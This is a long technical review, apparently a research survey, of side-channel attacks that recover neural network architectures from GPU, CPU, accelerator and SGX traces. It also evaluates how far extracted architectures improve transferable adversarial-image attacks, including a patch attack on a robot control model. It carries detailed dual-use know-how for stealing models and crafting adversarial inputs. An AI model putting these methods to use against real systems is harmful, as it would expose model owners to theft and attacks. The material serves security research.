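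The calculation requires the attacker to know the number format, and many language models store their weights in fewer than 16 bits. It also assumes that the attacker can tell the matrices apart and that the model reads every weight. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so the read volume would reflect only those weights and could change from one token to the next.

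DeepSniffer's published tests cover only image classifiers. In 2025, Mohammadi and colleagues still listed side-channel threats to transformers among the gaps in research.

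## Methods that recover dimensions more exactly

A ReLU's read volume gives one number for each feature map, so an attacker using DeepSniffer has to guess how that number splits into height and channels, and how large the filters are. Other attacks require less guessing because they also measure something else, such as the number of weights, the shapes of the matrices that a convolution multiplies, or the time each instruction takes. But they need a simpler chip, closer access to the machine or a trained predictor.

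### Accelerators where every transfer is visible

Hua, Zhang and Suh's ReverseCNN (2018) targets an accelerator chip that keeps its feature maps and weights in off-chip memory. The attacker can't look inside the chip, but sees the address and time of every memory request and whether it is a read or a write. Liu, Dachman-Soled and Srivastava restate the attack in their own notation in *Mitigating Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*.

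Read-after-write marks the boundaries between layers. When the chip first reads back something that a layer wrote, that layer has finished, and the number of addresses written by then is its output size. Addresses that the chip reads but never writes hold weights. No cache hides any of the traffic, so the attacker gets three exact sizes for every layer: its input F_in, its output F_out and its weights W. With square feature maps and filters, these give

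F_in = H_in² × C_in

F_out = H_out² × C_out

W = K² × C_in × C_out

The attacker applies the usual formula for output height once for the convolution and again for any pooling, because the accelerator writes its result to memory only after pooling. Liu and colleagues also rule out strides larger than the filter, filters wider than half the input, and padding as large as the filter.

DeepSniffer has no equation like the third one. Such an equation would rule out the 112 × 112 × 2 feature maps that the stride-1 assumption allowed at the end of ResNet-18, because a layer with two input and two output channels would need 768 × 768 filters to match the true number of weights. Those filters would be nearly seven times as wide as the feature map.

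Some wrong answers survive all three equations. Hua and colleagues' list of possible layers for AlexNet, an early image classifier, includes two versions of the second convolution:

| | True layer | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 27 × 27 × 96 | 27 × 27 × 96 |
| Filters | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 |
| Pooling | 3 × 3, stride 2 | none |
| Output | 13 × 13 × 256 | 26 × 26 × 64 |
| Output size | 43,264 | 43,264 |
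| Weights | 614,400 | 614,400 |

Doubling the filter size and dividing the output channels by four leaves the number of weights unchanged. Doubling the output height then restores the output size.

Running time can eliminate some of these alternatives. Liu, Zuzak and colleagues explain in *A Survey on Side-Channel-based Reverse Engineering Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* that the accelerator's running time is proportional to the number of multiplications, so the attacker can discard any candidate whose number of multiplications doesn't match the measured time. The measurement would have to be precise to distinguish the two layers above, because the true one takes 448 million multiplications and the alternative takes 415 million, about 7% fewer.

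AlexNet has five convolutions. Hua and colleagues list two options for the first, two for the second and third together, one for the fourth and six for the fifth, which gives 24 candidates for the whole network. As printed, three of the six options for the fifth have 3,538,944 weights, four times as many as the true layer. The weight equation should have excluded these three, leaving 12 candidates.

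Hua and colleagues trained all 24 candidates, and their validation accuracy ranged from 46.5% to 58.8%. The original scored 57.3%, and three of the others did better. The attack ends by keeping the most accurate candidate, so here the attacker would get the wrong architecture, but one that classifies slightly better than the original.

Repetition helps an attacker narrow the candidates for SqueezeNet, a more compact network. It consists largely of "fire modules", in which a 1 × 1 convolution feeds two parallel convolutions whose outputs are concatenated. Hua and colleagues found nine options for the first convolution, 12 for the fire modules and two for the last convolution, with 329 valid combinations. When they assumed that all the fire modules were identical, only one option remained for the modules and one for the last convolution, leaving nine candidates. These differed widely in accuracy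 after three passes through the training data, whereas SqueezeNet's designers had used about 70. An attacker could therefore drop the weakest candidates with little computation.

Liu and colleagues repeated the attack on four small networks. It left four candidates for the four-layer network, six for the five-layer, one for the seven-layer and eight for the eight-layer, so a deeper network does not necessarily leave more. They generated the memory traces with a simulator, so the traces had no missing or misassigned requests.

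These small candidate sets depend on exact counts, which a GPU's caches prevent.

### Partial views of an accelerator

*Bandwidth Utilization Side-Channel on ML Inference Accelerators* (2021) presents an attack that needs no addresses, only the bandwidth trace, a record of how busy the connection between the accelerator and its weight storage is from moment to moment. The accelerator can't load all the weights in advance, so the traffic continues while the network runs and varies from layer to layer. One classifier finds the boundaries between layers, and a second assigns a single set of dimensions to each stretch between them. The second classifier can choose only among the dimensions it was trained on, so it would probably get an unusual layer's dimensions wrong.

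Dataflow accelerators are harder to attack by monitoring main memory. Their processing units can pass data directly to one another, whereas a GPU's units have to fetch data from the memory hierarchy, so GPU attacks don't transfer directly. An attacker can measure power consumption instead. A 2025 attack on NVDLA, an accelerator design from NVIDIA, applied machine learning to power traces and recovered various dimensions of LeNet with more than 95% accuracy. LeNet is a very small network, so this result doesn't establish how well the method would work on a network like ResNet.

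### Pruned networks and edge effects

Some accelerators store only the non-zero numbers in a feature map. The volume the attacker measures then depends on the image as well as the dimensions, so the equation F_out = H_out² × C_out no longer holds. If the accelerator also skips weights that pruning set to zero, the weight equation fails too.

The compression creates a different leak, because the write volume now depends on how many zeros each feature map contains. Hua's team used this leak to learn about the weights, according to a survey by Liu and colleagues. An attacker chooses inputs that activate only certain parts of the network and counts the non-zero outputs. The attacker can then express each weight in terms of the layer's bias, a constant added to the result. This doesn't reveal the exact values, but it leaves far fewer possibilities.

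HuffDuff, an attack on accelerators for pruned networks, uses the edges of the image to find the dimensions. Suppose, for example, that the input is black except for one bright vertical line, and the layer is a convolution with stride 1 and half padding. A 5 × 5 filter overlaps the line at five horizontal positions when the line is well inside the image, but only four of those positions exist when the line is in the second column, and only three when it is in the first. A 3 × 3 filter overlaps the line at two positions when the line is in the first column and at three when it is further in.

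The attacker moves the line inwards one column at a time and counts the non-zero outputs. Pruning changes the count because it sets some of the filter's weights to zero. But as long as the line stays away from the edges, moving it only shifts the outputs sideways, so the count stays the same. The count stops changing after one column for a 3 × 3 filter, two for a 5 × 5 filter and, in general, (K − 1) / 2 for a K × K filter, so the attacker can find K without knowing which weights were pruned.

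If pruning removed the outer column of every filter in a layer, edge effects would make the filters seem smaller than designed. The attacker also can't determine the number of channels from edge effects and needs a second signal for that.

### Counting the blocks of a matrix multiplication

On a CPU, an attacker can learn height and channels separately. Yan and colleagues' Cache Telepathy exploits the fact that a convolution often runs as a matrix multiplication, in which three lengths determine the sizes of the matrices:

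m = H_out × W_out

n = C_out

k = K² × C_in

The ReLU estimate gives only the product m × n, so it can't distinguish a 56 × 56 × 64 feature map (m = 3,136) from a 112 × 112 × 16 one (m = 12,544). The size of a square filter is √(k / C_in), where C_in is the previous layer's n. In ResNet-18's 3 × 3 convolutions with 64 input channels, k is 576, and √(576 / 64) = 3.

Libraries such as OpenBLAS divide large matrices into blocks that fit in the CPU's caches. The block sizes are public. An attacker whose program runs on the same processor can use the shared cache to infer how many blocks the library goes through and how long each takes. OpenBLAS gives the last two blocks equal shares of whatever remains, so Yan and colleagues calculate m as

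m = (i − 2) × P + 2 × (t_small / t_normal) × P

where i is the number of blocks, P is the length of a full block, and t_small and t_normal are the times for one of the last blocks and for a full one. Suppose that P is 100 and m is 460. The library processes three blocks of 100 and two of 80. The attacker counts five blocks, finds that the last takes 80% as long as a full one, and gets 3 × 100 + 2 × 0.8 × 100 = 460.

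If a matrix is shorter than two full blocks, the attacker has no full block to compare with and gets only a range. This happened in many layers of ResNet-50, including one where the true m was 784 and the measured range was 524 to 1,536. Yan and colleagues narrowed the range using the previous layer, where they had measured 3,072 output positions (the true number was 3,136). A stride or pooling window of width s divides the number of positions by s². Of the possible results, only 3,072 / 4 = 768 lies in the range, so s must be 2.

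They found filter sizes in a similar way. For another convolution, k lay between 68 and 384, and the previous layer had a measured 118 channels. A 1 × 1 filter would make k equal to 118, and a 2 × 2 filter would make it 472, which is above the range, so the filter had to be 1 × 1. Rounding 118 to the nearest multiple of 64 then gives the correct channel count, 128. Although the measurements of 3,072 and 118 were about 2% and 8% too low, requiring whole numbers still gave the exact dimensions.

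Yan and colleagues can't use the matrix sizes to distinguish a convolution with a stride of 2 from a pooling layer with a window of 2, because both quarter the number of positions.

The size of the candidate set depends on the library and on how the attacker reads the cache. Flush+Reload, which detects when the victim uses a piece of code that both programs share, gives cleaner measurements. Prime+Probe needs no shared memory, since it detects when the victim displaces the attacker's own data from the cache, but it is noisier. Yan and colleagues report these numbers of candidates:

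| | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| No side channel | more than 5.4 × 10¹² | more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either technique | 16 | 512 |
| Intel's MKL library, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| Intel's MKL library, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

The bottom right figure is so large because MKL handles small matrices with a different routine, which Prime+Probe could not track. All the figures count only the five distinct layers of VGG-16 and the four distinct modules of ResNet-50. An attacker who didn't assume that the other layers and modules were repeats would have larger sets to search.

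Yan and colleagues also estimate the cost of training every candidate. If training one network takes two days on a rented GPU at $3 an hour, training all 16 costs about $2,000, all 512 about $74,000, and the 6,144 candidates with MKL more than $884,000. Whether the attack is affordable can therefore depend on which library the target uses, even though both compute the same result.

The attacker must know which library the victim uses and be able to run code on the same processor. Yan and colleagues consider this feasible in a shared cloud, where customers upload their own programs. They did not test convolutions that use Fourier transforms or other methods, though they expect similar attacks to work on them.

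### Reproducing the victim's cache trace

In GANRED (2020), according to a survey by Liu and colleagues, the attacker records the overall pattern that the victim model leaves in the CPU's cache, then builds a network whose pattern matches it. The attacker measures the match by the root-mean-square difference between the two traces, and does not need to analyse the library. GANRED is named after generative adversarial networks, in which one part produces candidates and another compares them with real examples.

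According to *DNN Latency Sequencing*, by Park, Kong and colleagues, GANRED searches one layer at a time. It tries every option for the first layer, keeps the one that matches the start of the trace, and moves on to the next. The number of comparisons is therefore the sum of the options for each layer rather than their product. With the options that Yan and colleagues allowed for each layer of VGG-16, the attacker would need 13 × 352 + 3 × 6 = 4,594 comparisons, instead of around 10³⁵ for whole networks. Each comparison requires running a network but not training it, because the weights hardly affect the cache pattern.

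GANRED recovered the exact structures of AlexNet, VGG-11, VGG-16 and VGG-19. All four are simple chains, which suit a search that adds one layer at a time. Branches and shortcuts would add more options to test at every step. A wrong choice early in the network could also lead to errors in later layers, since their inputs depend on that layer.

Park and colleagues point out that GANRED can find only dimensions in its predefined set of options. If a designer used a filter size or channel count outside that set, the attack would return the closest match or none. DeepSniffer's equations allow any whole number, so they leave the attacker with a huge set of candidates.

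### Page migration in unified memory

Unified memory makes read volumes less reliable. It also makes running times less stable, because a kernel's time includes waiting for data from the CPU's memory. Wang and colleagues found three replacement signals: the delay when a kernel requests a page (a fixed-size block of memory) that isn't in the GPU's memory, the time to move pages between CPU and GPU memory, and the amount of data moved. They modified Darknet, an open-source framework, to use unified memory and built their own set of test networks because they knew of no published set.

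Their 95% accuracy is for the order of the layers. The amount of data moved is the most promising of the three signals for recovering dimensions, because a layer's weights start out in the CPU's memory. Measuring that amount could supply the equation for weights that DeepSniffer lacks.

The measurement is coarse because transfers come in whole units. Suppose the system moves 64 KB at a time. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 147,456 bytes of weights and needs three units, so the attacker overestimates the weights by a third. The attacker can still identify the filter size, since 1 × 1, 5 × 5 and 7 × 7 filters would need 1, 7 and 13 units. With 512 input and 512 output channels, the 3 × 3 filters fill exactly 144 units, so the estimate is correct.

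This calculation assumes that each layer's weights start in a unit of their own and that the driver fetches nothing in advance. The signal may also be short-lived because the weights can stay in the GPU's memory once loaded. An attacker might therefore have to record the device as it processes its first image after starting up.

### Training a predictor on convolution traces

An attacker can also estimate dimensions without equations, by running thousands of convolutions with known dimensions on the same model of GPU and training a predictor on the results. Some earlier attacks worked this way. *Rendered Insecure* predicted the number of neurons in a network from memory writes and cache throughput, according to Wang and colleagues. MoSConS, which Liu and colleagues describe in their survey, shares a GPU with the victim and samples resource use each time the GPU switches between them. It uses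 LSTMs to identify the layers and their settings, and corrects mistakes with rules about how designers put networks together.

Li and colleagues give the clearest figures for dimensions. They needed a realistic attacker against which to test their protection tool, so they recorded about 50,000 traces of convolutions and trained a random forest, a predictor that averages the answers of many decision trees. It predicts the numbers of input and output channels separately. The dimension error rate adds the two relative errors:

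dimension error rate = |c − c\*| / c\* + |j − j\*| / j\*

Here c and j are the predicted numbers of input and output channels, and c\* and j\* are the true ones. If a convolution has 64 input and 128 output channels and the predictor gives 66 and 125, the rate is 2/64 + 3/128, or about 0.05.

The team tested three levels of access. With 200 trees, the average dimension error rates on validation traces were:

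| What the attacker measures | 224 × 224 inputs (ImageNet) | 32 × 32 inputs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 0.159 | 0.464 |
| Running time and memory traffic | 0.040 | 0.059 |
| Running time, memory traffic and cache counters | 0.023 | 0.014 |

Using 30 trees made almost no difference, so the information in the traces limits accuracy more than the size of the predictor does. Running time alone works much worse for small images, perhaps because fixed overhead makes up more of a short kernel's running time. The two columns also come from different GPUs, an RTX 3090 for ImageNet and a GTX 1660 for CIFAR-10.

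The predictor in the middle row uses each GPU kernel's running time, read volume and write volume. DeepSniffer records these three quantities for every convolution, but uses them only to recognise the layer. An error rate of 0.04 would mean an error of about 2% in each channel count if the two channel counts contribute equally to it. For a layer with 512 channels, that is an error of about ten channels, small enough that rounding to the nearest multiple of 64 gives the correct count.

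The predictor also works where the ReLU method cannot. Li and colleagues compiled their networks with TVM, which often fused kernels and left no separate ReLU to measure. The predictor could still learn the volumes of the merged GPU kernel.

However, it does not recover all the dimensions. Li and colleagues left out filter size, stride and padding because they "rarely change", although ResNet-18 uses three filter sizes and two strides. Leaving out filter size also makes the task easier, because layers with different filter sizes can have the same number of weights. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 channels in and out has 36,864 weights, the same number as a 1 × 1 convolution with 192 channels in and out. A predictor that considered both would have to tell them apart by their feature maps or running times.

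The traces were also unusually clean. Li and colleagues recorded them with Nsight Compute, which by default clears the caches before each kernel, and they assumed an attacker with accurate measurements to test their tool against the worst case. Their results for layer order suggest that error rates on validation data can be lower than on real networks. With running time and memory traffic, their sequence predictors had layer error rates of only 0.03 to 0.04 on random networks with ImageNet-sized inputs, but performed poorly on VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. The dimension error rates also come from validation data, so they may be too low for real networks as well.

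### Timing individual instructions in Intel SGX

Several of the CPU attacks fail when the network runs inside an SGX enclave, a protected area that Intel processors reserve for sensitive programs. Park and colleagues note that enclaves do not share memory pages with other programs, which rules out Flush+Reload. The last-level caches in modern Xeon processors make Prime+Probe less effective, which weakens both Cache Telepathy and GANRED. Intel has also updated its processors to obscure their power readings when SGX is in use.

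Their attack, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, measures time on a much finer scale. The attacker controls the operating system and repeatedly interrupts the enclave, usually after a single instruction, to record how long each instruction took. The enclave's contents remain encrypted, but the series of times depends on which code it runs.

Many instructions take about equally long, so timing a single one reveals very little, and the attack instead looks for patterns across many. It first divides the trace into functions, such as the routine for a convolution, and then into basic blocks, which are short runs of instructions without a branch. A trained model maps the resulting sequence to the architecture. An interrupt can come too early and cover no instructions, or too late and cover two, so Park and colleagues average several recordings of the same network to reduce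 noise.

Park and colleagues tested the attack on randomly generated networks in three software libraries. It recovered architectures with 97.3% accuracy in Darknet, 96.4% in TensorFlow Lite and 93.6% in ONNX Runtime. In Darknet, the attack identified the number of layers, their types and several important settings from the functions alone, with 99.2% accuracy. It needed the basic blocks to recover the remaining settings, which it did with an average accuracy of 90.9%.

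If a network had 20 settings, each recovered with 90.9% accuracy, and the errors were independent, all 20 would be right only about 15% of the time. An attacker could improve on this with constraints like those Yan and colleagues used, since a wrong setting in one layer often conflicts with the layers around it.

The attacker must know the library and its version, have a copy of the program to analyze, and run the network repeatedly, but needs no physical access or prior knowledge of the architecture. A cloud provider that hosts the enclave could meet these conditions. The method depends on interrupting the CPU between instructions, so it doesn't apply to a network running on a GPU.

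### The methods side by side

These attacks are hard to rank because they use different measures. A set of 16 candidate architectures should contain the true one if the attacker's assumptions hold, while an accuracy of 96% or an error rate of 0.04 describes a single answer that may be wrong in a few places. The networks also range from four-layer examples to ResNet-50.

| Method | Hardware | What the attacker observes | Main assumptions | Result |
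|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSniffer | GPU | Read volume of each ReLU | ReLU runs separately and misses the cache | ResNet-18 feature map sizes within about 1%; very large candidate set |
| ReverseCNN | Accelerator | Address and time of every memory request | No cache hides any traffic | 24 candidates for AlexNet; 9 for SqueezeNet if its modules are identical |
| HuffDuff | Accelerator for pruned networks | Changes in compressed volume near image edges | Attacker chooses the inputs | Edge effects give filter sizes but not channel counts |
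| Cache Telepathy | CPU | Number and duration of matrix blocks | Same processor; known library | 16 candidates for VGG-16 and 512 for ResNet-50 with OpenBLAS |
| GANRED | CPU | Cache trace of the whole network | Dimensions come from a predefined set | Exact structures of AlexNet and three VGG networks |
| Page migration | GPU with unified memory | Page faults, and size and time of transfers | Data move only when needed | 95% accuracy for layer order |
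| Random forest | GPU | Running time and memory traffic | Clean traces; filter size, stride and padding ignored | Dimension error rate of 0.04 to 0.06 |
| DNN Latency Sequencing | CPU with SGX | Time taken by each instruction | Control of the operating system; known library version | 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy |

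## What an attacker gains from an approximate architecture

Several of these methods recover dimensions more exactly than DeepSniffer, but Hu and colleagues also tested what an attacker could do with the approximate architecture it recovers, which by their account earlier hardware attacks had not done. They built networks from that architecture, used them to craft misleading images, and fed the images to the victim model. DeepSniffer doesn't extract weights, so they had to train the networks themselves.

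### The attack on ResNet-18

The victim model was a ResNet-18 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. DeepSniffer predicted its layer sequence with two small errors, a layer error rate of 0.032. It then combined the predicted sequence with four randomly chosen sets of dimensions, all different from the original's, and trained a substitute model for each.

They then searched for images that would mislead the four substitutes together, because an image that works on several networks is more likely to work on one the attacker can't examine. The method comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. Given a photograph x and a wrong answer chosen in advance, the attacker looks for an altered image x\* that minimises

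−log(α₁p₁(x\*) + α₂p₂(x\*) + α₃p₃(x\*) + α₄p₄(x\*)) + λ × d(x, x\*)

pᵢ(x\*) is the probability that substitute i gives to the chosen answer, and the α values are shares that add up to 1. The last term penalises large changes to the photograph, and λ sets the strength of that penalty.

Only the average probability matters, so an image can score well without misleading every substitute. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.7, so the first term is 0.36, the same as if all four were 0.7. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the images misled each network they were crafted on between 63% and 99% of the time.

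Hu and colleagues took 100 images from each of 10 classes. According to their preprint, some of the chosen wrong answers were close to the true class and others were far from it. The team ran the same attack with five groups of substitutes:

| Four substitutes | Success rate |
|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, Inception, AlexNet and a DenseNet | 14.6% |
| VGG-11, 13, 16 and 19 | 18.1% |
| DenseNet-121, 161, 169 and 201 | 25.5% |
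| ResNet-34, 50, 101 and 152 | 43% |
| Architectures extracted from the victim | 75.9% |

A label picked at random would match the chosen answer about once in 1,000 tries, so even the weakest group transferred to some extent.

In a second test, the team tried to make the victim mistake images from class 755 for class 255. This time they also drew random groups of four from their pool of public networks. These groups succeeded 17% of the time on average and 34% at best, and every group above 20% contained a ResNet. The extracted architectures beat all of them by a reported "40%". If that means percentage points, their success rate was about 74%, which fits a chart whose scale runs to 80%. A relative increase of 40% would give about 48%.

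Hu and colleagues list a pool of 14 networks, four of them ResNets, so nearly four in five random groups would contain at least one ResNet. The average was still 17%, so including one ResNet was evidently not enough.

### Missing comparisons

With 1,000 images, chance can shift each success rate by about three percentage points either way, so the choice of images does not explain the gap between 43% and 75.9%. The gap could still depend on the victim or on the four sets of dimensions, because the team tested only one victim and drew the sets only once.

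The experiment has no group with ResNet-18's exact dimensions, so how much the wrong dimensions lowered the attack's success rate is unknown. The rate was 75.9%, so exact dimensions could have added at most 24.1 percentage points and might have added nothing.

The ResNet group also lacks ResNet-18. Its shallowest member is nearly twice as deep as the victim, and three of the four use a different block, with three convolutions on the main path instead of two. The extracted architectures had the right depth, blocks and connections. Any of these could account for the extra 32.9 points. A group of 18-layer networks with the right blocks and arbitrary channel counts would have helped to separate them.

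Hu and colleagues describe the first three groups as attacks without knowledge of the architecture. An attacker who knew nothing about the architecture would have little reason to leave out ResNets, so the random groups are a fairer baseline. These groups average 17%, so using them as the baseline hardly changes the result.

The headline figure shows only that the attacker did not need exact dimensions to reach a high success rate against this victim. It is still unknown how much exact dimensions would have improved that rate.

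The abstract of the journal version, *A Systematic View of Model Leakage Risks in Deep Neural Network Systems* (2022), lists "exactly which parts of the model are most sensitive" among the problems that earlier research left unexplored, and proposes a scheme for reasoning about leaks as a whole. It repeats that extracted models significantly help in crafting adversarial images, but doesn't give a separate figure for the dimensions.

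### Reconstructed and exact architectures compared

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, made the comparison that DeepSniffer lacks, using a different side channel. They placed a $3 magnetic sensor beside a GPU's power cable and trained one neural network to recognise the layers from the signal and others to estimate each layer's dimensions. The estimates didn't always fit together, so the team adjusted them as little as possible, minimising

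Σ (x − x̂)²

where x̂ is the estimate for one dimension and x is the adjusted whole number. The adjusted values had to satisfy constraints like DeepSniffer's, such as each layer's output fitting the next layer's input. DeepSniffer picks at random among the dimensions that fit, whereas this method picks the ones closest to its measurements. The initial estimates for convolutions were 96% to 97% accurate on average.

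For each victim, the team trained one substitute on the reconstructed architecture and another on the exact one, starting from scratch both times. The images came from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and any wrong answer counted as a success. These are the success rates over 5,000 attempts, with the reconstructions made on four different GPUs:

| Victim | Reconstructed architecture | Exact architecture | Best of the other five architectures |
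|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 97.9% to 98.6% | 97.7% | 97.2% (ResNet-34) |
| ResNet-34 | 90.9% to 93.7% | 92.5% | 90.7% (ResNet-18) |
| ResNet-101 | 84.5% to 91.3% | 93.0% | 82.3% (ResNet-34) |
| VGG-11 | 61.9% to 64.7% | 60.2% | 54.0% (ResNet-101) |
| VGG-16 | 55.2% to 77.4% | 74.3% | 86.6% (ResNet-18) |
| AlexNet | 56.8% to 68.4% | 62.7% | 40.0% (VGG-11) |

Averaged over all six victims, attacks using the reconstructed architectures succeeded 78.9% of the time, compared with 80.1% for attacks using the exact ones. Small errors in the architecture therefore lowered the success rate by about one percentage point on average, although the worst reconstruction of VGG-16 lowered it by 19 points.

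This makes DeepSniffer's result more plausible but doesn't settle how much its errors weakened its attack. Most of the dimensions in these reconstructions were right, while all four sets that Hu and colleagues used differed from the original. Maia and colleagues also attempted a much easier attack. Against ResNet-18, a ResNet-34 did almost as well as an exact copy, so better dimensions could hardly have helped. They compare their success rates with DeepSniffer's 75.9%, but that figure is for forcing one particular answer out of 1,000.

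The architecture mattered far more for one of the less common networks. The team downloaded four little-known classifiers of handwritten digits that were not in its training data. Against one of them, a convolutional network, attacks using the exact architecture succeeded 88.4% of the time and those using the reconstruction 87.8%. Attacks using the other three architectures succeeded at most 23.9% of the time. An attacker who can choose only from public networks may have similarly low success when the victim's design is private.

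### Why transfer favours similar architectures

A transfer attack succeeds when an image optimised to fool one network also fools another. Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens with three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, using 100 ImageNet photographs that all five classified correctly. Images optimised on one network misled another 61% to 95% of the time when any wrong answer counted, but at most 4% of the time when the second network had to give a particular wrong answer.

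To explain this, the team examined how each network divides up the possible images. A photograph sits within a region of slightly altered versions that the network still classifies correctly. In the example they plotted, the boundaries of these regions nearly coincided for all five networks, so an image that leaves one region usually leaves the others too. Beyond those boundaries, however, the labels differed between networks, and the area where a network gives one particular wrong answer can be small or absent, which makes it much harder to transfer an attack that aims for a chosen answer.

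Related networks seem to agree more often about which wrong answer lies outside the boundary. In the same example, all three ResNets gave "orange" as their first wrong answer when the team altered the photograph in one direction. But the networks' gradients were almost at right angles for every pair, including the ResNets. A gradient gives the direction in which changing the pixels affects a network's answer most. So related networks can share mistakes even when they are sensitive to different changes, and these measurements do not fully explain why.

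Crafting images on several networks at once gave attackers their first substantial success at making another network give a chosen answer. Liu and colleagues crafted images on four of their five networks and tested them on the fifth. When the fifth was a ResNet, the other four included two related networks, and the success rate was 38% to 46%. The rates were 24% for VGG-16 and 11% for GoogLeNet, which had no relatives in the group. DeepSniffer's baselines are similar, at 43% with other ResNets and 14.6% to 25.5% without. Its 75.9% is well above every rate in the earlier experiment.

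(The changes were not tiny. For these images, the typical change to a pixel was about 30 on a scale from 0 to 255. Success rates from different studies are comparable only if they allow similar changes.)

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) directly tested how the architecture family of the substitute affects an attack. The study used 19 ImageNet classifiers from five families, crafting adversarial images on several networks from one family and using them to attack another network from the same or a different family. Images crafted on other ResNets made a ResNet misclassify 87% of the time, compared with 76% for DenseNets and between 39% and 57% for SqueezeNets and the two kinds of VGG. The ResNets got 30% of the unaltered images wrong, so the weakest of these attacks added little. DenseNets were also the best unrelated substitutes in DeepSniffer's test,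 perhaps because ResNets and DenseNets both carry feature maps past intermediate layers.

Across all the families, knowing the right one was worth only four points:

| What the attacker knows | Images misclassified |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so uses one network from each family | 82.2% |
| Family, predicted from the victim's answers | 85.7% |
| Family, known for certain | 86.2% |
| The whole network, including its weights | 100% |

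In DeepSniffer's test, knowing the right architecture family raised the attack's success rate by at least 17.5 percentage points. This gain is larger than the one Oh and colleagues found, probably because they counted any wrong answer as a success. Their uninformed attack already succeeded so often that it had little room to improve. DeepSniffer's attack had to force a chosen answer, which left much more room.

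Transfer depends on more than similarity. In the CIFAR-10 results above, all three ResNets misled VGG-16 better than an exact copy of it did. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) warns that a high success rate can come from the choice of substitute alone, so that a common way of testing overestimates transfer. DeepSniffer's extracted networks may also have been effective against ResNet-18 either because they resembled it or because their images transfer well to many networks. Testing the same images on a VGG or a DenseNet would have helped distinguish these explanations.

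A substitute's training also affects how useful it is to an attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) finds that models trained to resist adversarial images make better substitutes. To separate the effects of architecture, training method and size, it uses 36 architectures, each trained once in the standard way and once to resist adversarial images. It pairs eight substitutes with sixteen targets, because testing all 72 models against each other would take 5,184 combinations. Hu and colleagues write that they changed only the architectures from the earlier method, but they do not report how accurate the resulting substitutes were.

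Some researchers now measure how similar two networks are instead of relying on the names of their architecture families. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends that organisations test a model before release against at least two substitutes, one very similar to it and one very different. It ranks candidate substitutes by a score that compares the networks' internal representations.

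The pattern also appears in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), which attacks OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and written instructions. The attack adds a misleading patch to what the robot sees. Patches crafted on OpenVLA's direct ancestor cut the robot's task success rate to between 33% and 41%, depending on the version of the attack. Patches crafted on a model that shared OpenVLA's language component but not its visual one left the success rate at about 44% to 45%. Patches from a model that shared neither worked little better than a random patch. OpenVLA inherited trained weights as well as an architecture from its ancestor, so this experiment can't show how much the architecture contributes by itself.

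### Family, depth and scale

An attacker can use some of what DeepSniffer recovers before training anything. For ResNet-18, an attacker would find eight blocks with two convolutions each on the main path, arranged in four stages. A competitor could imitate that design and choose new channel counts.

If an attacker can send images to a device, opening it just to learn the network's architecture family is not worthwhile. Oh and colleagues correctly identified which of their five families a victim network belonged to 90.4% of the time from its outputs for 100 images, and 94.8% of the time with 1,000.

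Finer details take much more computation to get this way. The same team's best method predicted properties of small handwritten-digit classifiers, such as the number of layers and the filter size, with an average accuracy of 80.1%. But they first had to train thousands of such classifiers as examples, which they considered impractical for ImageNet networks. Hu and colleagues put one query-based search at 40 GPU-days (40 days on a single GPU) for a seven-layer chain whose layer types the attacker already knew. Reading the structure from memory traffic avoids this search, which saves more computation the deeper the network is.

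Approximate dimensions can leave a network's scale uncertain, because even exact feature map sizes are compatible with very different numbers of weights. ResNet-18's convolutions have 11,166,912 weights. The narrow network from the stride-1 calculation, which ends with two channels, has feature maps of exactly the same sizes, but with ResNet-18's filter sizes its convolutions would have only 15,516 weights, about 720 times fewer.

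### Training a copy

An attacker who wants a working classifier and has suitable training data can tolerate errors in the architecture, because training adapts the weights to whatever layers the network has. Maia and colleagues trained their reconstructed architectures on CIFAR-10 and compared them with the originals. The original ResNet-18 was 92.8% accurate, and its four reconstructions scored between 92.0% and 92.8%. For ResNet-101, the original scored 91.6% and the reconstructions scored between 91.4% and 91.9%.

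The AlexNet reconstructions beat the original's accuracy by more than three points, and some of ReverseCNN's wrong candidates for AlexNet also beat it. Accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether an attacker has found the right architecture.

Larger errors can reduce accuracy. The same team randomly altered AlexNet to make four variants, with one, two, two and five layers changed, and accuracy fell as the number of changes grew. These changes affected the types and number of layers, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of wrong channel counts in an otherwise correct sequence.

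These copies also had an advantage that an attacker may lack, because the team trained them on the same data as the originals and for the same number of passes. The architecture doesn't include the training data, which for some products may be harder to replace than the design. If the owner's training images are private, the attacker must collect others and perhaps label them with the outputs of the victim's model, which takes many queries.

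Equally accurate models can also behave differently. Two classifiers that are each right on 92% of images can disagree on up to 16% of them, if they never fail on the same ones. A copy that differs this much from the original might compete with it as a product but be a poor tool for finding its mistakes.

### Recovering the weights

Exact weights require exact dimensions, because the weights of a layer with 3 × 3 filters cannot fill one with 5 × 5 filters.

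The methods for recovering weights depend on the dimensions as well. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulate an attack that uses a processor's power consumption. A convolution computes each output as a running sum,

z_{i+1} = w_i × x_i + z_i

where x_i is an input, w_i the weight that multiplies it and z_i the sum so far. The attacker knows the network's input and tries many values for the first weight. Each value implies a different sum for every input image, and so a different pattern of power consumption. The attacker keeps the value whose pattern best matches the recordings, moves on to the next weight, and continues through the network layer by layer.

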